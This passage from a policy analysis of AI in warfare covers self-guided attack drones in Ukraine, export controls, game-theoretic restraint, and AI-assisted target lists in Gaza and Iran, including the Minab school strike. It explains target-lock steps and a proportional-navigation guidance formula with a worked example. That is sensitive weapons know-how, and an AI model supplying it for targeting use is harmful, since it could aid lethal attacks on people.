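The harm from these drones falls on countries other than Ukraine. Ukraine can reduce it without their consent but can't control Russian jamming, and the Baltic states can't set the drones' routes.

The drones end up in airspace that, unlike the high seas, belongs to a particular state, and the law already forbids them to enter it. A new geographic limit, like those being discussed in Geneva for autonomous weapons, would add little. Agreement on evidence would help more, for example through a joint investigation with access to wreckage and route files. Lithuania and Ukraine began such an investigation after the March crash.

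Ukraine has its own reasons to improve navigation, because a drone that crashes in Estonia has missed its target. It has less reason to move routes away from the border, since that could spare Russian oil terminals. Russia won't turn off its jammers while drones are attacking its ports. A ceasefire could change Ukraine's choice of routes and Russia's use of jammers, but a treaty about navigation software probably could not.

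Long-range drones and jammers are spreading, and Russian drones have already strayed into Poland and Romania. Countries that supply drones or their parts could require that the drones have a second way to determine their position and a way to end a flight that has gone wrong. Buyers would have little reason to object, because the same equipment helps the drone reach its target.

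## Drones that find and follow targets themselves in Ukraine

The drones that strayed into Estonia were flying to fixed coordinates, which is enough to hit a stationary target such as an oil terminal. A truck can move, so someone has to see it and steer the drone. For most of the war, a pilot did this using live video sent over a radio link. The link was weakest in the last seconds, when the drone dropped behind trees and buildings, and jamming could cut it. Both armies have therefore put software on their drones that can finish an attack without the pilot. Some of this software only follows an object the pilot has picked, and some also picks the object.

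### Following an object the pilot has marked

Target lock works in four steps.

1. **Mark.** The pilot sees an object in the video and puts a box around it.
2. **Match.** The software stores the pattern inside the box. In each new frame, perhaps 30 times a second, it looks near the last position for the patch most like that pattern and moves the box there.
3. **Update.** The object grows and changes shape as the drone approaches, so the software keeps replacing the stored pattern with a newer one.
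4. **Steer.** The box's place in the picture gives the direction to the object, and the autopilot turns the drone until that direction stops changing.

Sailors know the principle behind the last step. If another ship stays on the same bearing while it gets closer, the two will collide. A common guidance rule sets the drone's sideways acceleration at

a = N × V × ω

where *V* is the speed at which the drone closes on the target, ω is how fast the direction to the target rotates (in radians per second), and *N* is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. Suppose a drone closes on a truck at 30 metres per second while the direction shifts by two degrees, or 0.035 radians, each second. With *N* at 3, the drone has to accelerate sideways at about 3.1 metres per second squared, roughly a third of gravity.

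Only the first step needs a radio link. If jamming starts after the pilot has marked the truck, the drone carries on.

The software can follow a target without recognising what it is. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study from a Washington research institute, describes the target lock on the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone made of foam and plywood. The lock follows a moving object that stands out from its background but does not classify it as a tank or anything else, so only the pilot judges what the object is.

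As the technology improves, more time also passes between that judgement and the strike. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) reports that the range at which Ukrainian software could recognise a target and lock on had grown from 300 metres to about 1 km in combat, and 2 km in good conditions. At 100 km/h, a drone covers 300 metres in 11 seconds and 1 km in 36. Locking on from farther away lets the drone get through more jamming, but if the link is down, nobody can call off the attack if, for example, a bus pulls up beside the target.

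### Searching for a target

In target search, the drone looks for a target that nobody has marked. Before launch, people load a route or an area and a neural network that recognises certain kinds of object. In flight, the network draws boxes around anything that resembles one of these objects and scores each box. If a score passes a preset threshold, the drone attacks, using the same matching and steering as before.

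A drone that searches and attacks this way is an autonomous weapon system, while a drone that only locks onto a target its operator has chosen usually isn't. But the two can have the same airframe, camera and computer, and a software update could turn one into the other.

Claims that such weapons have been used in combat go back to 2021, when a United Nations panel of experts reported that government forces in Libya had used weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, against retreating troops in 2020. The panel said these weapons could attack without a data link, but it did not show that a Kargu-2 had picked its own target or killed anyone. The manufacturer said a person had to press a button before the drone could attack.

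There is better evidence from Ukraine of drones that find and follow targets themselves. The Russian V2U drones that Ukrainian specialists examined in June and July 2025 carried mobile-phone modems. Those recovered that October and November had no modem or other means of communication, according to CSIS, so no operator could have approved their targets. The drones reportedly run YOLOv5, an object-recognition program that anyone can download.

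On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian investigators think nobody was steering it. The drones, which flew in a group of about six, had cameras but no antennas, and none was transmitting. They carried a small Nvidia computer containing unencrypted terrain pictures and code that listed the kinds of target to attack. This is strong evidence that the group flew without human control, but somewhat weaker evidence about the drone that killed the three people, because the New York Times did not show its wreckage.

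Here people and software shared the choice. Operators picked the petrol station, and the software was supposed to find the propane tanks.

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, that ten drones cut their communication links near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some. The government has not confirmed this and officially says it does not field such systems. But Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine was using occupied Crimea to test drones that select targets independently. His statement is consistent with the official position only if testing drones against a real enemy does not count as fielding them.

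### How well the drones work, and how many there are

The most widely quoted success rates come from a 2025 CSIS study, which found that autonomous navigation, including the final approach, raised the share of drones that reached their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Units that had needed eight or nine drones per target could use one or two instead.

These figures call for some caution because they come from interviews with officers and the equipment's manufacturers, and because a hit could mean landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target. The study also describes the improvement as three to four times, which fits only the top of the manual range. Going from 15 to 75 percent would be a fivefold improvement. Still, even a threefold improvement would change what an army can afford. If a drone costs $500 and succeeds 15 percent of the time, each success costs about $3,300.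 If a $100 module raises the rate to 45 percent, that falls to about $1,300.

Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when its factories built nearly two million drones of all kinds. The technology became common in short-range drones in 2025 and in longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026, according to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026). By September 2026, Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of one such model, the Hornet, in three months, or over 100 a day. The Hornet can detect, track and attack targets autonomously. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that most of these strikes used AI guidance and targeting from the drone's American manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy. It is not public how often a person chose the target first, so not all 10,000 flights can be counted as cases of a drone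 finding its own target.

Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancets, an older and more sophisticated attack drone. The first Molniyas cost about $300 each and a Lancet about $50,000. CSIS found basic AI guidance on every mass-produced Molniya, so by then it was no longer limited to expensive weapons. The V2U is much less common, as far as anyone outside Russia can tell, and target lock probably still accounts for most AI-guided attacks on both sides.

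### How recognition fails

**The target disappears from view.** When a truck drives behind trees or smoke, the best match left in the picture may be something else. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. The footage can't show why, but the updating step may have gone wrong. Each new pattern includes a little background, and after enough updates the software may be following that instead of the target.

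**The target's appearance changes.** A truck looks different from the side and from behind, and it pitches and turns on rough ground. A Ukrainian pilot whose unit tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it worked poorly against vehicles on uneven terrain. Nets, snow or a sheet of metal welded to the roof can also make a vehicle look unlike anything in the training pictures.

Decoys can fool drones that find and follow targets themselves. CSIS reports that software can detect some decoys and camouflaged targets that people miss, but only if engineers keep retraining it on recent footage. A decoy only has to reproduce the features the software uses to recognize a target, and an enemy who captures a drone can test decoys against it until one works.

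**A civilian object resembles the target.** Soldiers and farmers both drive ordinary pickup trucks. In May 2025, seven V2U drones reportedly left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. According to CSIS, V2Us recognize targets by contrast, shape and motion. These features can distinguish a vehicle from the field around it, but they can't show whether its occupants are soldiers or civilians.

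The Zaporizhzhia strike does not belong on this list because nothing suggests that the software mistook a civilian object for a military one. People had trained the drone to recognise propane tanks and sent it to a petrol station in a city. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that it failed to get round a building on its way to the tanks. With more accurate software, the drone would have been more likely to blow them up.

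### Why a larger search area brings more mistakes

With a lock, the software has to keep hold of one object. With search, it has to reject every other object it passes. If a drone searches an area of *A* square kilometres containing *d* lookalikes per square kilometre, and the software mistakes each one for a target with probability *f*, the expected number of false matches is

A × d × f

Suppose an area contains 20 lookalikes per square kilometre, such as tractors and vans, and one real target. The software mistakes each lookalike for a target 1 percent of the time and recognises the real target 90 percent of the time.

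| Area searched | Lookalikes | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one | Share of expected matches that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km² | 20 | 0.2 | 18% | 82% |
| 10 km² | 200 | 2 | 87% | 31% |

The software is equally accurate in both rows. If the drone's camera covers a strip 200 metres wide, the drone would have to fly 50 km to search the larger area, a distance within the V2U's reported range. It can attack only once, so if it attacks a false match early in the flight, it never reaches the real target.

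Cutting the error rate to 0.1 percent would bring the second row back to 0.2 false matches. Engineers could also raise the threshold for attacking, but the drones would then miss more real targets. However, the figures in the table are calculated as if errors were independent, and often they won't be. If the network misclassifies one model of tractor as an armoured carrier, it may do so on every farm that owns one. A commander can reduce the risk more dependably by choosing a small area with few civilians. The area is one of the mission parameters, so limiting it doesn't require better software.

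### How the capability spreads

The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone is a Jetson Orin, a module that costs a few hundred dollars and that robotics companies use for ordinary machine vision. Nvidia confirmed the identification, denied selling the module in Russia and told reporters that it can't track every module sold through resellers. Ukrainian military intelligence found another in a new Russian cruise missile, with markings that dated it to March 2025, three years into the wartime export restrictions.

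CSIS examined 705 sensors, processors and memory units that Ukraine had recovered from Russian drones. American companies made about 57 percent of the processors and 69 percent of the memory units. Chinese companies made less than 9 percent of all the parts, but China is the main route by which Western parts reach Russia.

Software is even easier to get. Engineers on both sides start with free programs and retrain them on their own pictures. Target lock also reduces the skill an army needs, since a soldier can learn to use an AI-assisted drone in half an hour to a day.

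An enemy that captures a drone can copy its hardware within weeks, so Ukrainian companies encrypt their software. The Russian developers of the Zaporizhzhia drone did not encrypt theirs, so Ukrainian specialists could read its list of targets.

Improvements made to weapons in one war can spread to others through exports. Iran supplied Russia with Shahed drones and helped it build a factory for them. Russian engineers then improved the navigation and added computer vision to some. In 2026 Iran reportedly used the Russian-made version against the United Arab Emirates, though it is not clear that those drones had computer vision.

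Training data may matter more than any of this, because a network trained only on parade photographs will recognise targets poorly in mud and smoke. On 12 March 2026 Ukraine announced that it would let allies train AI models on its battlefield data, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). The collection includes millions of labelled frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. The Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data* describes a platform on which companies can train models without direct access to the sensitive databases. CEPA's *Ukraine's World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* explains that each company gets data suited to its purpose, while Ukraine keeps the full collection.

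Ukraine has good reason to guard the collection. *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) treats it as strategic leverage, which would shrink if anyone could copy the data. But a model trained on the pictures contains much of what is useful in them, and once a partner takes the model home, Ukraine can't limit where it goes by controlling the database. Ukraine could write conditions into its contracts, such as a ban on reselling the model or using it to search for targets near civilians, and partners who want next year's data would have a reason to comply.

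### What export controls cover

Two international arrangements cover drone exports, and both leave licensing to each member government. The Missile Technology Control Regime places its strictest controls on drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, and it also lists smaller ones with that range. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers military drones, civilian drones that meet a minimum flight time and can fly beyond their operator's sight, and some parts and software. Russia and Ukraine joined both arrangements in the 1990s, but China and Iran belong to neither.

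The Missile Technology Control Regime's thresholds made sense when only large drones were dangerous. The Molniya-2 carries a few kilograms of explosive up to 80 km, which is far below those thresholds. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers it as a military drone, but this has little effect when a country can build the airframe from plywood and buy the electronics from a shop.

Software exports are harder to control. The Wassenaar Arrangement exempts software in the public domain, which includes YOLOv5. A version retrained to find tanks would probably need a licence, but the smaller versions of the program are under 20 megabytes and can be emailed across a border. The sender also keeps the original, so no stock goes missing. The same code can count cars in a car park, so it is hard for an official to tell what a buyer wants it for.

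Export controls can still raise prices and delay deliveries. They work best on products that few companies make and armies need in large numbers, such as processors and thermal cameras. A country acting alone would mostly divert trade to its competitors, so the main producing countries would have to act together to achieve even this modest effect.

### A game of restraint

Suppose two rival states each choose whether to deploy drones that search for targets themselves. In this example, each state would rather neither deployed them than both did, but would most like to be the only one that does.

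| | State B restrains | State B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **State A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **State A deploys** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by deploying and 3 by holding back. If B deploys, A gets 2 by deploying and 1 by holding back. Whatever B does, A does better by deploying, and the same holds for B. Both therefore deploy and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) uses the drone war between Russia and Ukraine to illustrate the pressure it creates.

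Now suppose the states agree to restrain, and a state that cheats pays a penalty *F* if someone detects it, which happens with probability *p*. Cheating on a partner who complies is worth 4 − *pF*, and complying is worth 3. The gain from cheating disappears when

4 − pF ≤ 3, or pF ≥ 1

The expected penalty must therefore be at least 1. At exactly 1 the state is indifferent, and above 1 it does better to comply. A penalty of 1 is enough if detection is certain, but if the chance of detection is one in four, the penalty has to be 4, which equals the cheater's whole payoff. A software ban would need a penalty toward the high end of this range, because violations would be hard to detect when inspectors can't see from outside which mode a drone is in.

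A penalty that could sustain cooperation may also fail to start it. If nobody punishes a state for deploying after its rival has, a state that expects its rival to deploy will still get 2 by deploying and 1 by restraining. For cooperation to start, each state needs to believe that the other will hold back.

If the states interact repeatedly, retaliation can replace a formal penalty. Suppose each state holds back until the other cheats, then deploys permanently. A cheater gains 1 in the first round and loses 1 in every later round. Cheating brings no net gain if the state values each round at least 50 percent as much as the one before. If the victim needs four rounds to notice, the threshold rises to about 84 percent.

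The payoffs are invented, and the conclusion depends on their order. A state that deploys search drones also risks hitting its own troops and wasting drones on tractors. If these risks lowered the lone deployer's payoff below 3, a state would have no reason to break mutual restraint, even without a penalty.

### A country under attack

Ukraine can also fairly object that the two states aren't equals, as they are in the game. Russia invaded, and it has far more soldiers. Giving up a weapon that replaces soldiers would hurt Ukraine more, and for Ukraine the 1 in the table might mean occupation. A country that may lose the war this year also has little reason to value later rounds. Fedorov argues in NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* that machines should do the fighting whenever possible because this saves Ukrainian soldiers' lives.

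This is a convincing objection to a ban on possession. Ukraine could not tell whether Russia had deleted its software, and Russia could reinstall it overnight.

This argument is less convincing against limits on use. An army could keep search drones but allow them only in areas that civilians have left, against vehicles that don't resemble civilian ones, and for a few minutes at a time. Elsewhere, a pilot would have to mark the target. International humanitarian law already binds defenders as well as attackers, so even a country fighting for survival may not attack civilians. A Small Wars Journal article similarly recommends international standards for testing and accountability rather than a total ban that adversaries might ignore.

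Such limits would sacrifice little military advantage in a city, where a search drone is most likely to kill the wrong people. They would sacrifice more on the supply roads behind the Russian front. Military trucks share those roads with civilian traffic, and jamming may cut the link before a pilot can mark a target, so requiring the pilot to lock on first would let some of the trucks through. Ukraine might reasonably refuse to accept that disadvantage on its own, but that would not justify letting drones choose targets at a petrol station.

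### Self-guided drones and the four tests

The harm falls on another country because that is where the enemy is. The state that launches the drone can prevent most of the mistakes by limiting where and when it can attack, and which types of target. But that state suffers little of the harm when those limits are loose, and Russia has continued to use the V2U despite civilian casualties.

The attacks take place on a state's territory and existing law applies to them, so there is no gap like the one on the high seas.

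Whether an army's restraint depends on its rival showing the same restraint varies with the drone's function. Neither army will give up target lock, and there is little reason to ask them to, since a person still picks the target. Restraint on search depends on the rival where drones lose contact with their operators and targets are plentiful. It depends on the rival much less in towns, so a government could forbid search there by its own orders.

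The spread of these drones is the best reason for international action, but it also shows how little that action could achieve. Producers of processors and cameras could work together to slow the supply of those parts, but nobody can recall software that has already spread. Rules on how armies use the software would still apply after every army has it.

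## AI-assisted target selection in Gaza and Iran

A search drone in Ukraine selects targets in flight from what appears on its camera. Armed forces also use AI earlier, in offices and command centres, to list people and places to attack. These systems are not autonomous weapons, because an officer approves each strike before an ordinary aircraft or missile carries it out. How well this approval protects civilians depends on what the officer checks first.

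### From phone records to a target list

An army looking for fighters in a city may have phone records, drone video, intercepted messages and informants' reports. Software could turn these into a ranked list of people in five steps.

1. **Link.** The software works out which phones, faces and addresses belong to the same person. If a man gives his old phone to his cousin, the cousin may inherit his record.
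2. **Score.** Engineers train a model on people whom analysts have already identified as fighters. The model then scores everyone else by how closely their data resemble the fighters' data. Frequent calls to a known fighter might raise a score, but the fighter's brother and doctor also phone him often.
3. **Cut.** The software sorts people by score, and a commander chooses the score above which they go on the list.
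4. **Locate.** A phone signal or a camera shows where the person is now.
5. **Plan.** Staff choose a weapon and prepare the strike.

An analyst can check the result after any of these steps. Early mistakes are harder to notice in later checks, because an officer who sees a name, a location and a proposed weapon may have no reason to ask whose phone it was.

Other systems start with places or leave the choice of target to planners, and they go wrong in different ways.

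| What the software produces | Example | A typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for people | Lavender (Israel) | A civilian's data resemble a fighter's. |
| Proposed buildings | Gospel (Israel) | The building has changed use, or families live in it. |
| One combined picture for planners | Maven Smart System (United States) | An old record looks as reliable as a new one. |

### What Israeli officers said about Lavender

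Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, is the best-known account of a system that scores people. It is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Fortune (2024) reports that +972 also shared their accounts with the Guardian.

The officers said that in the first weeks of the war in Gaza, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The system covered low-ranking members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as well as commanders. The army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists and did not require them to examine the raw intelligence behind a name. In the passage that Longreads (2024) reprints, one officer said people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and described spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure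 it was a man.

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings as targets. The Conversation cites an earlier +972 report that Gospel generated targets "almost automatically" and that a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory". A third system, Where's Daddy?, reportedly tracked people on Lavender's list and alerted the army when they went home, often to their families.

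Six officers can't show how every unit worked, and only one of them gave the 20-second figure. But they had all used Lavender, and the army could check their accounts. If its computers log each approval, the records would show how long reviewers spent on each name and how many names they rejected. Israel could publish those totals without exposing an informant.

### Why most of a list can be wrong

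The size of the population matters as much as the quality of the software. In a hypothetical example, an army runs a classifier on one million people, of whom 10,000 (1 percent) are lawful targets. The classifier flags 90 percent of the lawful targets (its sensitivity) and 2 percent of everyone else (its false-positive rate).

- Flagged correctly: 10,000 × 0.90 = 9,000
- Flagged wrongly: 990,000 × 0.02 = 19,800

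Only 31 percent of the 28,800 people on the list are lawful targets. An official could still truthfully call the classifier 98 percent accurate, because it correctly leaves 970,200 civilians off the list. Civilians outnumber lawful targets 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among civilians puts more names on the list than a high success rate among lawful targets.

A person on the classifier's list has nearly a one in three chance of being a lawful target, compared with one in 100 for a person picked at random. The list is therefore useful for deciding whom to investigate, but it is a terrible basis for deciding whom to kill, because more than two-thirds of the people on it are not lawful targets.

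The same software does much better on a different group. If the army ran it only on 1,000 people whom drones had filmed at a weapons depot, and half of them were fighters, it would correctly flag 450 fighters and wrongly flag 10 other people.

### What a reviewer has to add

A reviewer who relies on the same phone records as the classifier will tend to make the same mistakes. To improve the list, the reviewer needs evidence the classifier didn't use, such as a recent photograph or a separate informant. Suppose this check approves 90 percent of the lawful targets on the list and 5 percent of the other names. This would leave the army with 8,100 correct names and 990 wrong ones. A second check of the same quality, again with new evidence, would reduce the wrong names to about 50.

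The check the Israeli officer described would do far less. If every lawful target were a man and half the people flagged by mistake were women, confirming that each person flagged was male would leave 9,000 correct names and 9,900 wrong ones.

Fifty analysts working eight hours a day would need 36 days to check all 28,800 names at half an hour each, but only a little over three hours at 20 seconds each. A commander who wants targets tomorrow will be tempted to choose the shorter check. Noah Sylvia of RUSI told The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that the faster tempo of war puts commanders under greater pressure to create targets quickly.

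Reviewers may also defer to the machine even when they have time to check, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London institute, worries that approval could become "a mere formality". In the example, suppose reviewers properly check one name in five and approve the rest unread. They would approve about 8,800 lawful targets and 16,000 other people, so only 35 percent of the approved names would be correct, only slightly better than with no review. An army could measure this bias in exercises by adding known false targets to the list and counting how many its reviewers approve.

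### How a list grows

A commander who runs out of names can lengthen a target list without rewriting the software, by lowering the score required for inclusion. Suppose a classifier screens one million people, of whom 10,000 are lawful targets, and the lower threshold raises its sensitivity from 90 to 95 percent and its false-positive rate from 2 to 5 percent. The list would gain 500 lawful targets and 29,700 people who are not lawful targets.

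Adding data can have a similar effect. If an army knows 1,000 fighters and each of them phones 30 people, a list of their contacts has at most 30,000 names. If each contact also phones 30 people, adding those people could bring in up to 900,000 more. Many of these names would be duplicates, but a list that analysts made to decide whose calls to study could still cover much of a city. If another office then treats it as a list of suspects, the people on it are no longer protected by the purpose it was made for.

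Commanders can also accept more civilian deaths. According to Nordot, officers told +972 that the army allowed a strike on a low-ranking Hamas member to kill 15 or 20 civilians, and a strike on a commander to kill as many as 100. At 15 per strike, 100 strikes on low-ranking members could kill 1,500 civilians within the limit. If the classifier wrongly identified a target as a Hamas member, there is no military advantage to weigh against the deaths.

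People chose Lavender's cut-off, the 20-second check, the strikes on homes and the number of acceptable deaths, although officers' accounts sometimes make it sound as if the software ran the campaign. A different army could use the same software only to decide which suspects to investigate for a month.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to a White House count cited by Klare. These included more than 2,000 command posts and 1,500 air defence targets.

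Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, confirmed on 11 March that they were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data. In remarks quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, he added that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

The main tool was the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Cooper's command was feeding it data from 179 sources by 2024. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around possible targets in live video. A user can select a box, compare the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result, all on one screen. During planning for Iran, Maven also suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according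 to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes.

Maven also included Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic. According to CSIS, such models let analysts question the data in ordinary language and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Sources disagree about what Claude did in Iran. The Decoder reports that Claude, as part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* that US forces used Claude extensively but it did not draw up target lists. Both accounts could be partly right, since Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as one part of a much larger system,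 and a user could ask it to sort a list that other software had made.

The gain in speed is easier to establish. In US Army exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a targeting team that had more than 2,000 members in the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS thinks software like this can speed up decisions without losing rigour. That may be true of gathering data, which Maven's first director said used to take 97 percent of analysts' time. But each member of the smaller team handles 100 times as many targets, and the published comparison doesn't include an error rate.

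The speed of AI-assisted targeting did not win the war with Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that nearly nine months later Iran was still attacking US forces and the few tankers using the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 people died, most of them children. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) calls the attack the deadliest reported strike of the war.

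The school building had once belonged to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards. Satellite pictures examined by the Washington Post show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016. The school also had its own website. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst had noted changes at the site years before the war, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because their computer systems were not connected.

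Sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed repeated warnings that their intelligence was out of date. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Egypt Independent reports that two of the sources said the commanders bypassed them for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

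Published accounts disagree about whether AI played a part in the Iran school strike. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that the site was probably already on a target list, since the United States had been planning for a war with Iran for decades. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Klare, however, describes a preliminary military assessment in which the school ended up on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision. The Pentagon could help settle this by releasing records showing when the building entered the database, whether Maven changed its rank, and who approved it as a target.

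Semafor argues that AI might have prevented the strike, because even an internet search would have turned up the school. Software is well suited to comparing old target records with recent images and business listings. But the commanders already had warnings and approved the targets anyway, so better software would have saved the school only if someone had acted on its findings.

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Minab and in Lamerd, where a strike the same day killed 22 people. The mission found that the school building was "the intended point of impact", according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article for the campaigning news site Antiwar.com, says the mission also found that the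 United States acted recklessly when it targeted the school. US Central Command denies responsibility for the Lamerd strike, and no published evidence connects it to an AI system.

The link to AI is clearer in an older case. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, identifies the occupants as three farm workers on their way home. Two died and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim that they were civilians harmed by mistake. The software apparently worked as its designers intended by finding a vehicle, but people were responsible for finding out who was inside.

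Shabibi also finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, another of the places where US forces first tried it. According to the article's headline, harm increased, but the number of US strikes that used Maven's algorithms remains classified, so the increase alone is not enough to conclude that the software caused it.

### Whose decision is it?

The United States could have fixed everything that reportedly went wrong at Minab by updating the database, connecting its computer systems and heeding its own warnings. Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth scaled it back dramatically, according to Michigan Public (2026). Congress could restore it. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had picked the school, the Air Force Times reports. A Senate committee has voted to limit Hegseth's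 travel money until he releases the investigation, according to Amnesty International USA. Hudson recommends a domestic rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm.

Parents in Minab cannot vote for Congress, and people in Gaza cannot vote in Israel. The officials who decide how carefully to check a target list answer to voters who may benefit from a faster campaign and will not be on the list. By mid-September the Pentagon still had not released its findings on the school in Minab, and Iranian families had no obvious way to make it do so.

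Radeljić (2026) adds in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* that AI splits responsibility among designers, data engineers, officers and politicians until none of them is fully responsible for a strike. This is less of a problem legally than it sounds, because a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever officer or program made the mistake. In practice, though, it fairly describes Minab, where database staff, analysts and commanders could each blame someone else. Radeljić wants the people most affected to be at the centre of decisions about these systems.

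No army will show an enemy population its target list before a strike, but disclosure afterwards is more feasible. States could agree to record how each target got onto a list, who reviewed it and for how long, and to show those records to outside investigators when many civilians die. A government can do this on its own, but it has little reason to if it expects the records to embarrass it. The United Nations mission had to work without published findings from the Pentagon, and the mission's report is not binding.

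### The companies that supply the software

Maven's suppliers are American, so both the companies and the US government have some influence over other countries' use of it. NATO acquired a version in 2025, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Five people told the Washington Post that the Israeli military also uses Maven. The United States could require foreign buyers to keep approval records or recheck old targets, but it would be asking its allies to follow rules it did not follow itself in Minab.

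When companies have refused to take part, the main effect has been a change of supplier. Google left Project Maven in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. After the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over limits on military use of Claude, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX agreed to supply AI for classified networks.

Suppliers may have more effect through the way they design their software. Palantir could show the date of the last check beside every target, or block approval until someone had opened a recent image of it. The customer could still ask for a way to bypass the block, and after Minab it seems likely that a commander in a hurry would use it. If the software logged every bypass and the commander couldn't delete the log, investigators could at least see who had bypassed the block.

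### Target lists and the four tests

The people harmed are outside the country that runs the system, but that country can prevent much of the harm by requiring fresh evidence for each target and limiting how many targets one reviewer handles in a day.

As in Ukraine, the strikes hit targets on land rather than on the high seas, and existing law covers them. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence violates the duty to take feasible precautions. The Geneva talks may not cover these systems unless governments decide that linked sensors and software count as part of a weapon.

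Careful review puts an army at a disadvantage against some targets but not others. A mobile missile launcher may leave within minutes, so an army that takes an hour to check will miss some that a less careful rival would hit. Buildings don't move, so there is time to check them. The United States had years to check the building in Minab, and doing so would have avoided the use of several missiles. The United States could require thorough review of fixed targets regardless of what Iran or anyone else does.

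The software is spreading through alliances and sales, and any army that can hire programmers could build a less polished version. The data may be harder to get. Lavender needed detailed records on a large share of Gaza's people, which Israel could collect because it had watched them for years. Governments that already monitor their own populations have similar records, and export controls on targeting software would not remove them.

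## What national rules cover, with the United States as the main case

The Pentagon has had written rules for weapons that choose their own targets since November 2012, when Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive is an instruction from the department's leaders to its own staff and forces. Congress didn't pass it, and it doesn't bind the CIA, as Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) points out.

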